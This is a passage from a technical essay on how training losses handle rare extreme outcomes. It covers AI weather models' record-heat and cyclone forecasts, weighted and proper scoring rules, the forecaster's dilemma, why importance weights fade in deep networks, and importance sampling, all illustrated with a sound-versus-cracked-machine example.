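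Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that much of this pattern comes from the training loss. Squared error is lowest when a model forecasts the conditional mean, the average of all outcomes that could follow from the current situation. If tomorrow could bring 36, 38 or 40°C with equal probability, the best forecast under squared error is 38°C, which is too low whenever 40°C occurs.

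A simple model shows how the error grows. Let $X$ be tomorrow's temperature relative to normal, and write $X = M + \varepsilon$, where $M$ is the part that today's weather determines and $\varepsilon$ is chance. The ideal forecast under squared error is $M$. If both parts are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, and $M$ accounts for a share $\rho$ of the variance of $X$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[M \mid X = x] = \rho x.$$

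On days that turn out $x$ degrees above normal, the ideal forecast is therefore too low by $(1-\rho)x$ on average. With $\rho = 0.9$, it falls short by 1 degree on days 10 degrees above normal and by 1.5 degrees on days 15 degrees above. Because the ideal forecast varies less than the real temperature, it exceeds a threshold three standard deviations above normal about 40% less often. So the ideal forecast would also predict too few records, and its average error would grow in proportion to how far the temperature is above normal. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in general terms.

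This explanation is incomplete, however. Wessel and colleagues say that HRES does better on records because a single physical simulation does not shrink toward the average. But if HRES were one random draw from the correct distribution, its random part would be independent of the real weather's random part. On days that turned out $x$ degrees above normal, its average would therefore also be $\rho x$, and its squared error would be larger than that of the ideal average. So HRES must have had some other advantage on the records, or the AI models must have fallen short of the ideal average. One possible advantage is its finer resolution. Another is that Zhang and colleagues scored it against data from its own forecasting system, although it still did better when they scored both kinds of model against that data. However, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that changing only the reference data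 can reverse the ranking of deterministic models on the 2020 records.

Forecasts that understate extremes are also poor evidence that a model has merged extreme and ordinary situations. A model that forecasts 38°C before a possible record and 33°C before an ordinary hot day has distinguished the two, even if the record turns out to be 40°C. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) tests how much information such forecasts contain by converting each model's single forecasts into probabilities with the same statistical method and scoring the results. GraphCast and Fuxi forecasts were more informative than HRES forecasts about extremes in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds. Training under an averaged loss had not removed this information, and a better output could use it.

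### Probabilistic forecasts of record heat

A model that forecasts a whole distribution doesn't have to reduce it to an average. Wessel and colleagues tested two such models on temperatures over land in 2022. WeatherGen, an operational version of GenCast, generates possible futures by diffusion, which means removing noise step by step. WeatherNext 2 learns by minimising the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most $z$, and $x$ is the temperature that occurs, then

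$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,x) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}\bigr]^2\,dz.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}$ is 1 if the temperature was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. The score therefore adds up the squared error of a yes-or-no forecast at every possible threshold. Like log loss, it is a proper scoring rule.

Each system produces an ensemble of several dozen possible forecasts. Wessel and colleagues counted the heat records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble. They also compared the number of records that occurred with the number that the forecast probabilities implied, and measured the reduction in squared error of those probabilities relative to the physics-based ensemble. The last two columns are for forecasts three days ahead.

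| Ensemble | Records above every member | Observed records divided by forecast records | Reduction in squared error on records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| Physics-based with statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | about 0.97 | 24% |

The share of missed records is not enough to rank the systems, because the statistical correction reduced it as much as the AI models did, partly by predicting too many records. The other two columns are more informative because they also count false alarms.

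A forecast is tail-calibrated if extremes occur as often as it implies and are as severe as it implies. For a threshold $t$ and an outcome $Y$, the first condition is

$$P(Y \ge t) = \mathbb{E}[1 - F(t)].$$

The second concerns only the cases above the threshold, where the forecast distribution of the excess must match what occurs. Both AI models came close to meeting both conditions, even at record levels, although neither had a special loss for extremes. (The section "Reweighting the loss toward rare outcomes" covers losses that enforce tail calibration.)

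The size of the advantage depends on which data count as the truth. The main comparison used the European Centre's own analysis, which contains 795,818 heat records. ERA5, an alternative reconstruction of past weather, contains 622,799, and only 317,268 records appear in both. When scored against ERA5, the two AI models lost much of their lead, and the physics-based ensemble gave better record probabilities at some times of day. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models led again. A grid cell averages over an area and cannot reproduce every local peak, but someone who relied on the hottest member of an AI ensemble would still have underestimated 50–52% of the station records, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

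Van Velthoven and colleagues tested how the advantage changes for more extreme events. They compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based one on a coarser grid, raising the threshold in steps beyond the local record. For heat, the AI models' relative advantage grew as the threshold rose, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted too many extreme records. For wind, their advantage shrank at higher thresholds and longer forecast ranges. The scores covered both records and ordinary days, and some of the AI models' gains came mainly from fewer false alarms on ordinary days.

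### Cyclone tracks and peak winds

Cyclones are a harder test than heat because a storm's path and its strength can both be unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than physics models overall, but did poorly on rare tracks with sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023. A single forecast is a poor summary when a storm may either turn or continue straight, because the average position lies between the two paths. The comparison doesn't show whether Pangu-Weather also failed to recognise the conditions that precede a turn.

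Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 cyclones. They scored each forecast of a storm's position by log loss, using a probability density fitted to the ensemble members' positions. This score rewards an ensemble for covering two possible paths instead of averaging them. On storms from 2025, FGN, the method behind WeatherNext 2, beat the physics-based ensemble in about 90% of cases, and GenCast beat it in 78%. The score used only ensemble members in which a tracking program could find the storm, and it required at least 10 of them, so these percentages cover 41 of the 53 storms.

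Forecasts of peak winds were less accurate. FGN and GenCast both tended to underestimate them at short and intermediate forecast ranges, while the physics-based ensemble was closer to the reference. Both AI ensembles also had calibration errors. Average scores can hide such problems even when they cover only the area around a storm. For storms from 2021 to 2023, GenCast had a better average score near cyclones than FourCastNet 3, the third AI model, but underestimated peak winds more.

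The training data may explain part of this. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds, and FGN and GenCast were trained on ERA5 before a final stage of training on the more realistic European analysis. After that stage, their wind intensities still resembled those in ERA5. If so, that part comes from inaccurate winds in the many cyclones the models were trained on, not from merging or the weight of rare events in the loss.

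*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* supports this explanation. It describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a probabilistic model trained on atmospheric data and a dedicated cyclone database. The model forecast intensity better than specialised regional physics models did, even though its input had a much coarser resolution. The large-scale data therefore contained more information about intensity than earlier global models had extracted. As in the wax experiment, adding the dangerous quantity to the training targets improved the result without more detailed input.

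### Weather records are not one-in-a-million failures

The weather results favour losses that score a whole distribution over losses that reward a single average. They do not isolate the effect of the loss, because the models also differ in design, training years and starting data. Two of the ensembles that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested began with training for single forecasts. U-Cast was then trained only briefly on the CRPS, while ArchesWeatherGen adds a generative stage to a forecaster trained on squared error. Both beat the physics-based ensemble on heat records, which suggests that a network trained for single forecasts can retain much of what a probabilistic forecast needs.

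Training with the CRPS produced well-calibrated forecasts of record heat, but the CRPS is one of the losses least sensitive to merging the sound and cracked machines. For a yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 or 0, it is the squared error of the forecast probability, so the merge would raise it by $w(1-w)e^2$, the same quadratic amount as before.

Frequency accounts for part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues found 162,751 heat records in the 2020 data, which covered 244,450 grid cells at 732 times, so about one value in 1,100 was a record. An event with a probability of one in a million would have occurred about 179 times in the same data. Records are also local. A temperature that has never occurred in London in July is common in other places, so a model trained on global data has many similar days in its training set. Sun and colleagues withheld cyclones from every ocean, so their model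 had no similar examples from elsewhere.

Predictability matters even more. Record-breaking heatwaves usually develop from weather patterns that are visible days ahead and make a record likely. Suppose such patterns occur in one case in 1,000 and lead to a record half the time. Merging them with ordinary weather would raise the log loss by about 0.0036 nats per case. If cracked machines are equally rare, merging them with sound ones raises it by only 0.0000007 nats, about 5,000 times less, because even a cracked machine almost never fails in a given cycle. Under squared error, the increase is 25 million times smaller for the machines.

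## Reweighting the loss toward rare outcomes

A training loss that averages over experience counts each outcome in proportion to its frequency. The most direct remedy is to multiply some terms of the loss by an extra weight. That weight can depend on what happened, on the situation beforehand, or on which quantity the model is forecasting. The true probability still minimizes the expected loss if the weight depends on the situation or the quantity, but not if it depends on what happened.

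### Weights on the outcome

Suppose an engineer multiplies the log loss by $\lambda$ whenever a machine fails and leaves it unchanged whenever the machine keeps running. For a cracked machine, a forecast of $p$ then has the expected loss

$$-\lambda e \ln p - (1-e)\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at

$$p^* = \frac{\lambda e}{\lambda e + 1 - e}.$$

With $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and $e = 0.0001$, the forecast that minimises this loss is about 0.091, or one failure in 11 cycles for a machine that fails once in 10,000.

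Anyone who knows the weight can remove this tilt. The weighting multiplies the odds of failure by $\lambda$, so the true probability is

$$e = \frac{p^*}{p^* + \lambda(1-p^*)}.$$

This amounts to subtracting $\ln\lambda$, here 6.9, from the log-odds. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) give the general rule for continuous outcomes, such as temperature, in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. If the true density is $g(y)$ and the weight is $\lambda(y)$, the best forecast under the weighted loss is proportional to $\lambda(y)g(y)$. Dividing that forecast by $\lambda(y)$ and rescaling it recovers $g$.

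Reweighting introduces this tilt, but it also makes merging the sound and cracked machines raise the loss much more. At $w = 1/2$, merging now raises the loss by about 0.033 per visit instead of 0.000035, and at $w = 0.001$ by 0.0007 instead of 0.0000007. The average weight per visit is at most 1.05 in either case, so the change does not come from scaling up the whole loss. The effect is even larger for squared error, because the two machines' best forecasts now differ by 0.09 instead of 0.0001. At $w = 1/2$, merging now raises squared error by 0.0022 instead of $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$.

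Giving rare failures more weight can make their loss outweigh a penalty on information in the latent state. With DreamerV3's penalty and a weight of 1,000 on failures, better failure forecasts alone justify recording the mark if it stays in memory for three cycles, instead of about 2,000.

Correcting the tilt does not undo an earlier merge, because the correction only brings the shared forecast to $we$. The weight also adds no data, so an estimate of $e$ from ten failures has a typical error of about 30% whatever the value of $\lambda$.

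Without a correction, the tilt produces false alarms. Rudy and Sapsis (2021), in *Output-weighted and relative entropy loss functions for deep learning precursors*, trained networks to predict extreme events in two simulated fluid flows. They divided each squared error by the probability density $p_y$ of the true outcome $y$, and the resulting models often predicted too many rare events. Their adjusted loss therefore multiplies the squared error of a prediction $\hat y$ by

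$$\frac{1}{p_y(y)} + \frac{p_y(y)}{p_y(\hat y)}.$$

The second term is large when the prediction is rarer than the outcome, as in a false alarm. Rudy and Sapsis report much better predictions of extremes with losses of this kind. But the weight depends on the prediction as well as the outcome, so the simple correction above no longer applies.

### The forecaster's dilemma

As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the best forecast for a cracked machine approaches a 100% chance of failure. Judging forecasts only after a disaster creates the same incentive, because it gives every uneventful case a weight of zero. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They cite the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, after which an Italian court sentenced six scientists to prison for failing to warn the public. The scientists were later acquitted.

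Lerch and colleagues use simulated outcomes to demonstrate the problem. Each outcome is drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 2/3 and a mean that changes from case to case. Across all cases, the outcomes have mean 0 and variance 1. The perfect forecaster knows the mean in each case. A second forecaster always forecasts the overall distribution, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to the perfect forecaster's mean. Lower scores are better.

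| Forecaster | Log loss, all cases | Log loss, highest 5% of outcomes | Censored likelihood, same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.164 |
| Overall distribution | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.205 |

The extremist scores best when only the highest outcomes are counted. The censored likelihood in the last column also concentrates on high outcomes, but it is a proper scoring rule and ranks the perfect forecaster first. In *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* (2011), Gneiting and Ranjan had warned that forecasters can game an earlier test based on weighted likelihoods. They also proved that multiplying a proper scoring rule by any weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper.

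The dilemma is most serious when outcomes are hard to predict. If the known mean explains most of the variation, the perfect forecaster scores best even on extreme outcomes. A cracked machine's failure is nearly unpredictable, because nothing the model observes shows in which cycle it will happen.

Two of the tests in the previous section are open to this objection. A driving model that generated a collision in every scene would score 100% on a test containing only real crashes. Measuring errors only on days of record heat favours a model that predicts temperatures that are too high.

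### Weights on the situation

A weight that depends only on the situation before the outcome does not bias the predicted probabilities. In each situation, it multiplies the loss on failures and on uneventful cycles by the same factor, so the true probability remains the best forecast.

Suppose an engineer gives visits to cracked machines a weight of $v$ and visits to sound ones a weight of 1. Merging them then raises the loss by

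$$v\,w\,e\,\ln\left(1 + \frac{1-w}{vw}\right).$$

At $w = 0.001$ and $v = 1{,}000$, this is 0.00007, about 100 times the unweighted figure. It cannot exceed $(1-w)e$, which is less than 0.0001, however large $v$ is. As $v$ grows, the shared forecast approaches the cracked machine's true risk, leaving only a slight overestimate of the risk for sound machines.

The weight can still change a decision. At $w = 0.001$, the merged forecast rises from one in ten million to about one in 20,000. An operator who stops a machine whenever the risk exceeds one in a million would then stop every machine instead of none. Stopping every machine prevents the failures, but its extra cost is about 1 per visit, ten times the extra cost of never stopping.

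This method also requires knowing in advance which situations matter. An engineer who can pick out the cracked machines in the log already knows about the mark, and could train the model to predict it directly. Giving all machine visits a weight of 1,000 needs no such knowledge and multiplies the merging penalty by 1,000. But it also multiplies the penalty for losing any other detail of those visits, including harmless paint, by the same factor, so the failure forecast gains no priority over the details that compete with it for space in the latent state.

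Sometimes a measured quantity can stand in for danger. Dumitrescu, Peignon and Thomas (2026), in *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series*, forecast series such as natural gas prices, which can climb for a while and then collapse. From an extreme price, the forecast can have two peaks, one for a further climb and one for a collapse. They give extra weight to forecasts that start from an extreme current value, whatever happens next. If a set $\mathcal{E}$ of the $T$ training examples has extreme starting values, each of these has the weight

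$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{|\mathcal{E}|}}.$$

They use this weight twice, once when drawing examples and once in the loss, for a combined weight of $T/|\mathcal{E}|$. If 5% of the examples are extreme, the combined weight is 20.

Dumitrescu and colleagues say that this weighting makes their network overestimate extremes everywhere, and they correct it with a separate calibration set. Since the weight depends only on the input, a network that fitted every situation exactly would need no correction. The distortion must come from an imperfect fit, in which errors on ordinary inputs count less than errors on extreme ones. Their simulations use a calibration set of 1,000 observations, which would be far too small for the machines, because even 1,000 cycles of cracked machines would usually contain no failure.

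### A separate loss for the hazard

An engineer can instead leave the main loss alone and add a separate, heavily weighted forecast of failure. If $y$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the new loss is

$$L = L_{\text{world}} + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[-y\ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p)\bigr].$$

The weight $\kappa$ applies to both outcomes, so the added term is a proper scoring rule for any value of $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1{,}000$, the term increases the loss from merging at $w = 1/2$ by 0.035 per visit, about as much as weighting failures by 1,000 does. The best forecast for a cracked machine is still 0.0001, and the extra weight does not increase the loss from ignoring harmless paint.

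The engineer has to label failures in the log but doesn't need to know their causes. The model must also predict the outcome before it happens, from the earlier latent state and the action, which rules out DreamerV3's continuation flag.

A plain failure forecast treats all failures alike. If they differ in severity, a censored likelihood can score both their probability and their severity. Let $A$ be the set of harmful outcomes, $f$ the forecast density and $P_f(A)$ the probability that the forecast gives to $A$. The loss is

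$$-\ln f(y) \text{ if } y \in A, \qquad -\ln\bigl(1-P_f(A)\bigr) \text{ otherwise.}$$

The loss depends on the full shape of the forecast inside $A$, but outside $A$ it depends only on the total probability of harm. If "failed" is the only harmful outcome, the loss is the ordinary log loss for a failure forecast.

Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, derive the censored likelihood from a general method that scores the forecast's shape within the region of interest and adds a proper score for the probability that the outcome falls in that region. Without the second score, a forecast of one disaster in ten cycles and a forecast of one in a million would score the same if they had the same shape within the region.

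The CRPS, which adds up squared errors over every threshold $z$, also has a proper weighted version. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies each squared error by a weight $\omega(z)$:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl[F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\bigr]^2\,\omega(z)\,dz.$$

The weight depends on the threshold, not the outcome. A forecaster who predicts a storm is therefore still penalized if the day is calm, which removes the incentive to exaggerate. The score can also change how forecasters rank. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) mentions a case in which meteorologists predicted temperature extremes better than automated guidance did, as measured by a threshold-weighted squared error.

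The weighted CRPS is still a squared error for the machines, though, so the penalty for merging remains quadratic in $e$. The table compares the methods, each with a weight of 1,000.

| Training loss | Best forecast for a cracked machine | Merging cost, $w = 1/2$ | Merging cost, $w = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, no weight | 0.0001 | 0.000035 | 0.0000007 |
| Log loss, weight on failures | 0.091 | 0.033 | 0.0007 |
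| Log loss, weight on cracked machines | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.00007 |
| Separate log loss for failure | 0.0001 | 0.035 | 0.0007 |
| Separate CRPS for failure | 0.0001 | 0.0000025 | 0.00000001 |

Proper weighting helps only if the model has to make errors somewhere, since otherwise every strictly proper loss gives the same forecast. Lerch and colleagues found a similar limit when they used scores to choose between two forecasts. When one forecast was true, tests based on ordinary log loss identified it at least as reliably as those based on weighted scores. Holzmann and Klar reply that weighted scores are meant for forecasts that are good in the region of interest and poor elsewhere. A world model with limited capacity is in a similar position, since a weighted loss lets it forecast failures better while producing blurrier images.

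### Training wind forecasts for the tail

In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off on wind speeds at 124 British weather stations. Their models turn the Met Office's three-day forecasts into probability distributions. The team defined extreme winds as those above 12.5 metres per second, which made up about one observation in 40.

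The simplest of the three models is a linear one that outputs the centre and spread of a truncated normal distribution. A neural network outputs the same two numbers, and a generative network produces 250 possible wind speeds without assuming a distribution. Wessel and colleagues trained each model on the CRPS, then tried adding one of three penalties:

- **Overall miscalibration.** If a forecast is calibrated, the probability it gave to a wind no stronger than the one that occurred is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many cases. The penalty is the average departure from an even spread.
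- **Tail miscalibration.** This makes a similar check using only winds above the threshold. It also multiplies the values by the number of extremes that occurred, divided by the number forecast, so it covers both how often extremes occur and how severe they are.
- **Threshold-weighted CRPS.** The weight is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it.

The next table gives the percentage improvement over training on the CRPS alone when each penalty is multiplied by 5. Negative numbers mean the forecasts got worse. For the two networks, the figures compare averages over 100 training runs.

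| Model | Added penalty | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS above threshold | CRPS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Overall miscalibration | −10 | 17 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Linear | Tail miscalibration | 65 | −187 | −1.2 | −4.8 |
| Linear | Weighted CRPS | 45 | −14 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Neural | Overall miscalibration | −59 | 41 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Neural | Tail miscalibration | 2 | −16 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
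| Neural | Weighted CRPS | 49 | 10 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Generative | Overall miscalibration | 33 | 15 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Generative | Tail miscalibration | 57 | −42 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Generative | Weighted CRPS | 49 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The weighted CRPS was the most dependable choice. It reduced tail miscalibration by 45–49% in all three models and worsened the overall CRPS by no more than 0.2%. The tail penalty had larger side effects. It worsened the linear model's overall calibration by 187%, but that figure exaggerates the harm because the calibration was good to begin with. In absolute terms, the model's tail calibration improved by more than its overall calibration worsened.

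The 100 runs of the neural network also show that an average score reveals little about extremes. The runs differed only in their random starting weights and training order. Their CRPS and overall calibration were nearly the same, but their tail calibration ranged from reasonable to very poor. Both tail-focused penalties greatly reduced this variation. The tail penalty helped the worst runs most and sometimes slightly harmed the good ones, so its average gain for this model is only 2%.

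Wessel and colleagues also tried a penalty that measured the severity of extremes but not their frequency. It improved the shape of the forecast above the threshold but made every other measure much worse, for much the same reason that a forecaster who overpredicts extremes wins in the forecaster's dilemma.

A penalty on tail miscalibration would not make the model separate the merged machines, because its single-cycle forecasts are already calibrated and the penalty is zero. A weighted score worsens when the model merges them, because it also rewards telling high risks from low ones. The wind results are encouraging for moderately rare events, but a wind that occurs once in 40 observations supplies far more examples than a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cycles. Wessel and colleagues lacked the data to test higher thresholds.

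### Why weights can fade during training

The calculations so far assume that training reaches the minimum of the weighted loss and that this minimum depends on the weights. The second assumption can fail for large networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained a network to tell 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with relative class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they found no clear relation between the weights and the number of images classified as dogs.

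The networks had learned to classify every training image correctly. Once that happens, a network can keep lowering its log loss by becoming more confident, and it no longer has to trade errors on cats against errors on dogs. Let the margin $m$ be the network's score in favour of the correct label. For large margins the log loss is close to $e^{-m}$ (here $e$ is the base of natural logarithms), and a weight $\lambda$ changes it to

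$$\lambda e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln\lambda)}.$$

The weight therefore acts like a fixed reduction in the margin, about 5.5 for $\lambda = 256$. That is more than half of a margin of 10 but only about half a percent of a margin of 1,000. As the margins grow, the weight influences the boundary between the classes less and less.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that when a straight boundary can separate the training classes, gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the boundary that maximises the smallest margin, whatever the weights. But it does so slowly. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks as $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned a language model on pairs of sentences, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes through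 the data to settle, while people normally fine-tune that model for three or four. Weights can therefore matter a good deal in a training run of ordinary length.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to squared error and to very wide networks. A linear model with more parameters than examples can fit the data exactly in many ways, but gradient descent from a given starting point can reach only one of these fits, however the examples are weighted. The result also covers weights that change during training, as they do in many of the methods in "Training on the worst losses".

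Regularisation can preserve some of the effect of weighting. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters did so, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. The parameter penalty keeps the margins from growing without limit, so a fixed reduction in the margin continues to matter. The effect of the weighting then depends on the strength of the penalty, which makes it hard to choose either on principle. Zhai and colleagues prove that, to preserve the effect in wide networks, the penalty must be strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

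Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the shape of the loss instead. They replace its exponential tail with one that falls as a power of the margin, roughly $m^{-\alpha}$. A weight then acts differently:

$$\lambda m^{-\alpha} = \left(\frac{m}{\lambda^{1/\alpha}}\right)^{-\alpha}.$$

The weight now divides the margin instead of subtracting from it, so its relative effect stays the same as the margins grow. On two image datasets with rare groups, this weighted loss beat weighted log loss by up to 9 percentage points in test accuracy, even though the networks fitted all their training data. The weights that worked best were larger than the class imbalance itself. For a linear model with $\alpha = 1$, the weight should in theory be the cube of the imbalance, or 1,000 for classes in a ratio of 10 to 1.

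Recent work confirms that the effect of weighting fades during training and studies when weights can still help. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the test on cats and dogs and again found that differently weighted networks ended up with similar predictions. According to *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026), weights can speed up learning early in training and help when training stops before the network fits everything. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies weights for retraining only the last layer of a network when that layer has fewer parameters than there are examples and so cannot fit them all.

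### Failures that happen by chance

A network can correctly label every photograph in a set of cats and dogs, but it cannot fit both outcomes when two visits to a cracked machine look identical and only one ends in failure. In that case the weighted loss has its minimum at a finite forecast, such as 0.091, so in principle the weights on chance failures do not lose their effect. Xu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for linear classifiers, in which the weights keep their effect on the part of the data that no boundary can separate.

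In practice, no two recorded visits are exactly alike, so a large network can memorise which one ended in failure. Byrd and Lipton tested a similar case by reversing 5% of the training labels at random. The network could still fit all the labels, and the weights again had little effect. The effect of the weights therefore depends on whether the network memorises individual outcomes, which it can do even when the process is random.

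Even when a rare failure has a large weight, a network can lower its loss more by memorising the failure than by learning what raises the risk. In the earlier example of a log with 10,000 visits and one failure, suppose that the failure has a weight of 1,000. Learning that the mark raises the risk lowers the total loss by about 650, while memorising the failure lowers it by about 3,350. A network that memorises the failure will forecast almost no risk for other cracked machines. Subtracting 6.9 from its log-odds to correct for the weight will then divide an estimate that is already too low by about 1,000.

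The margin-based loss from Wang and colleagues does not solve this problem. They designed it for labels with a right answer, and it produces a score instead of a probability. It keeps the loss weights effective after a network has fitted every training label, but a network can forecast failures usefully only if it does not fit every outcome.

The theory for squared error also constrains very small probabilities only loosely. Zhai and colleagues' theorem allows a regularised network with training error $\varepsilon$ to differ from an unweighted one by an amount of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. A model that forecasts the true risk of both machines has a training error of about 0.000025 at $w = 1/2$, whose square root is 0.005. Ignoring constant factors, the theorem allows a difference 50 times as large as the cracked machine's risk.

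Loss weights are most likely to have a lasting effect when a model sees each transition only a few times, or when training stops as soon as the loss on held-out failures begins to rise. Another option is to freeze the world model and retrain a small failure head, which has too few parameters to memorise single visits. Retraining the head can correct a poor forecast if the latent state still records the mark, but it cannot separate machines to which the encoder assigns the same latent state.

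## Sampling rare events more often

If half the visits are to cracked machines and each training batch holds 256 visits, only about one batch in 80 contains a failure. Developers can sample the recorded failures more often or generate new ones. Doing either makes training less noisy but doesn't guarantee that the model will distinguish sound machines from cracked ones.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means drawing examples from a distribution in which rare events are common, called the proposal, and then weighting them to undo the change. Let $p(i)$ be the true probability of example $i$, $q(i)$ its probability under the proposal, and $g_i$ the gradient of its loss. The average weighted gradient is

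$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{p(i)}{q(i)}\,g_i\right] = \sum_i q(i)\,\frac{p(i)}{q(i)}\,g_i = \sum_i p(i)\,g_i = \mathbb{E}_{p}[g_i].$$

Every proposal that gives all the relevant examples a positive probability produces the same expected gradient. The choice of proposal affects only the noise in the gradient estimate, which a good proposal reduces.

The reduction in cycles is clearest for estimates of $e$ itself. After $N$ ordinary cycles of a cracked machine, the typical relative error is $\sqrt{(1-e)/(eN)}$, so reaching an error of 10% takes about 1,000,000 cycles. Under a proposal that fails half the time and gives every failure the same weight, the relative error is $1/\sqrt{N}$, so 100 cycles are enough to reach 10%.

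That weight would be $e/0.5$, so an engineer would have to know $e$ already to use it. In practice, the engineer changes something whose probabilities are known. Suppose a simulator draws a random shock in each cycle from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a cracked machine fails when the shock exceeds 9.21. The engineer does not know this limit, but can raise the mean shock until half the cycles fail, at about 13.3. Larger shocks now have smaller weights, and this variation adds noise. Reaching an error of 10% takes about 1,300 cycles, still almost 800 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

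Training benefits in the same way. *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training* (Kutsuna, 2025) uses a result from *Variance Reduction in SGD by Distributed Importance Sampling* (2015) that the least noisy proposal draws each example in proportion to its true probability times the size of its gradient. For example, when the forecast for a cracked machine is already correct, a failure is about 10,000 times rarer than an uneventful cycle, but its gradient with respect to the log-odds of failure is about 10,000 times larger. The best proposal therefore draws the two outcomes equally often, which reduces the variance of the gradient by a factor of 2,500. In Kutsuna's terms, a batch of 256 cycles then has an effective size of 640,000. Every batch also contains failures, which should help an optimiser such as Adam that has trouble when failures are thousands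 of batches apart.

Sampling rare events more often from a fixed log adds no information. If the log contains ten failures, the sampler repeats the same ten, which gives a large network more chances to memorise them. Importance sampling supplies missing examples only when it draws new cycles from a machine, a test rig or a simulator.

### Full correction leaves the merging cost unchanged

With fully corrected weights, every model has the same expected loss as before, including one that merges the machines. At $w = 1/2$, merging still raises the expected loss by 0.000035 nats per visit. If a penalty on information made merging worthwhile under plain sampling, it still does.

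Only extra weight that the correction leaves in place can change this. Prioritized experience replay, a common method for training agents from stored experience, has a setting for how much to leave. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, describe how it draws examples with large errors more often and then raises the correcting weight to a power $\beta$ between 0 and 1. If a sampler draws failures $R$ times too often relative to uneventful cycles, the weight left on each failure is

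$$R \times R^{-\beta} = R^{1-\beta}.$$

For a cracked machine, $R = 10{,}000$ makes failures about as common as uneventful cycles. The table shows the effect of correcting less and gives the loss from merging per visit in the original log.

| Correction $\beta$ | Weight left on failures | Best forecast for a cracked machine | Merging cost, $w = 1/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.000035 |
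| 0.5 | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0035 |
| 0.25 | 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.033 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The leftover weight biases the forecast, as any weight on the outcome does (see "Reweighting the loss toward rare outcomes"). Prioritized replay usually raises $\beta$ to 1 by the end of training, so the extra pressure to keep the mark is gone by then.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that any loss on unevenly sampled data has the same expected gradient as some other loss on evenly sampled data. For example, if the sampler draws examples in proportion to their error and applies no correction, training on squared error becomes training on cubed error. The forecast that minimizes cubed error for a cracked machine is about 0.01, which is a hundred times too high.

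They also tested how much of the benefit comes from the sampling itself. On a standard set of simulated robot tasks, they replaced prioritized sampling with uniform sampling and a matching change to the loss, and the agents performed about as well. This suggests that some of the benefit of prioritized replay comes from the changed objective, though these agents were learning the value of actions rather than a world model.

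### Replay buffers that favour rare events

In *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards*, Kaushik, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2018) trained a robot arm to pass through a waypoint before reaching its goal. The state included a switch that flipped at the waypoint, so an episode contained at most one flip. They observed that such rare transitions have little effect on the likelihood, even though a good policy depends on them. Because their model also learned its own noise level, it could treat the flip as an outlier.

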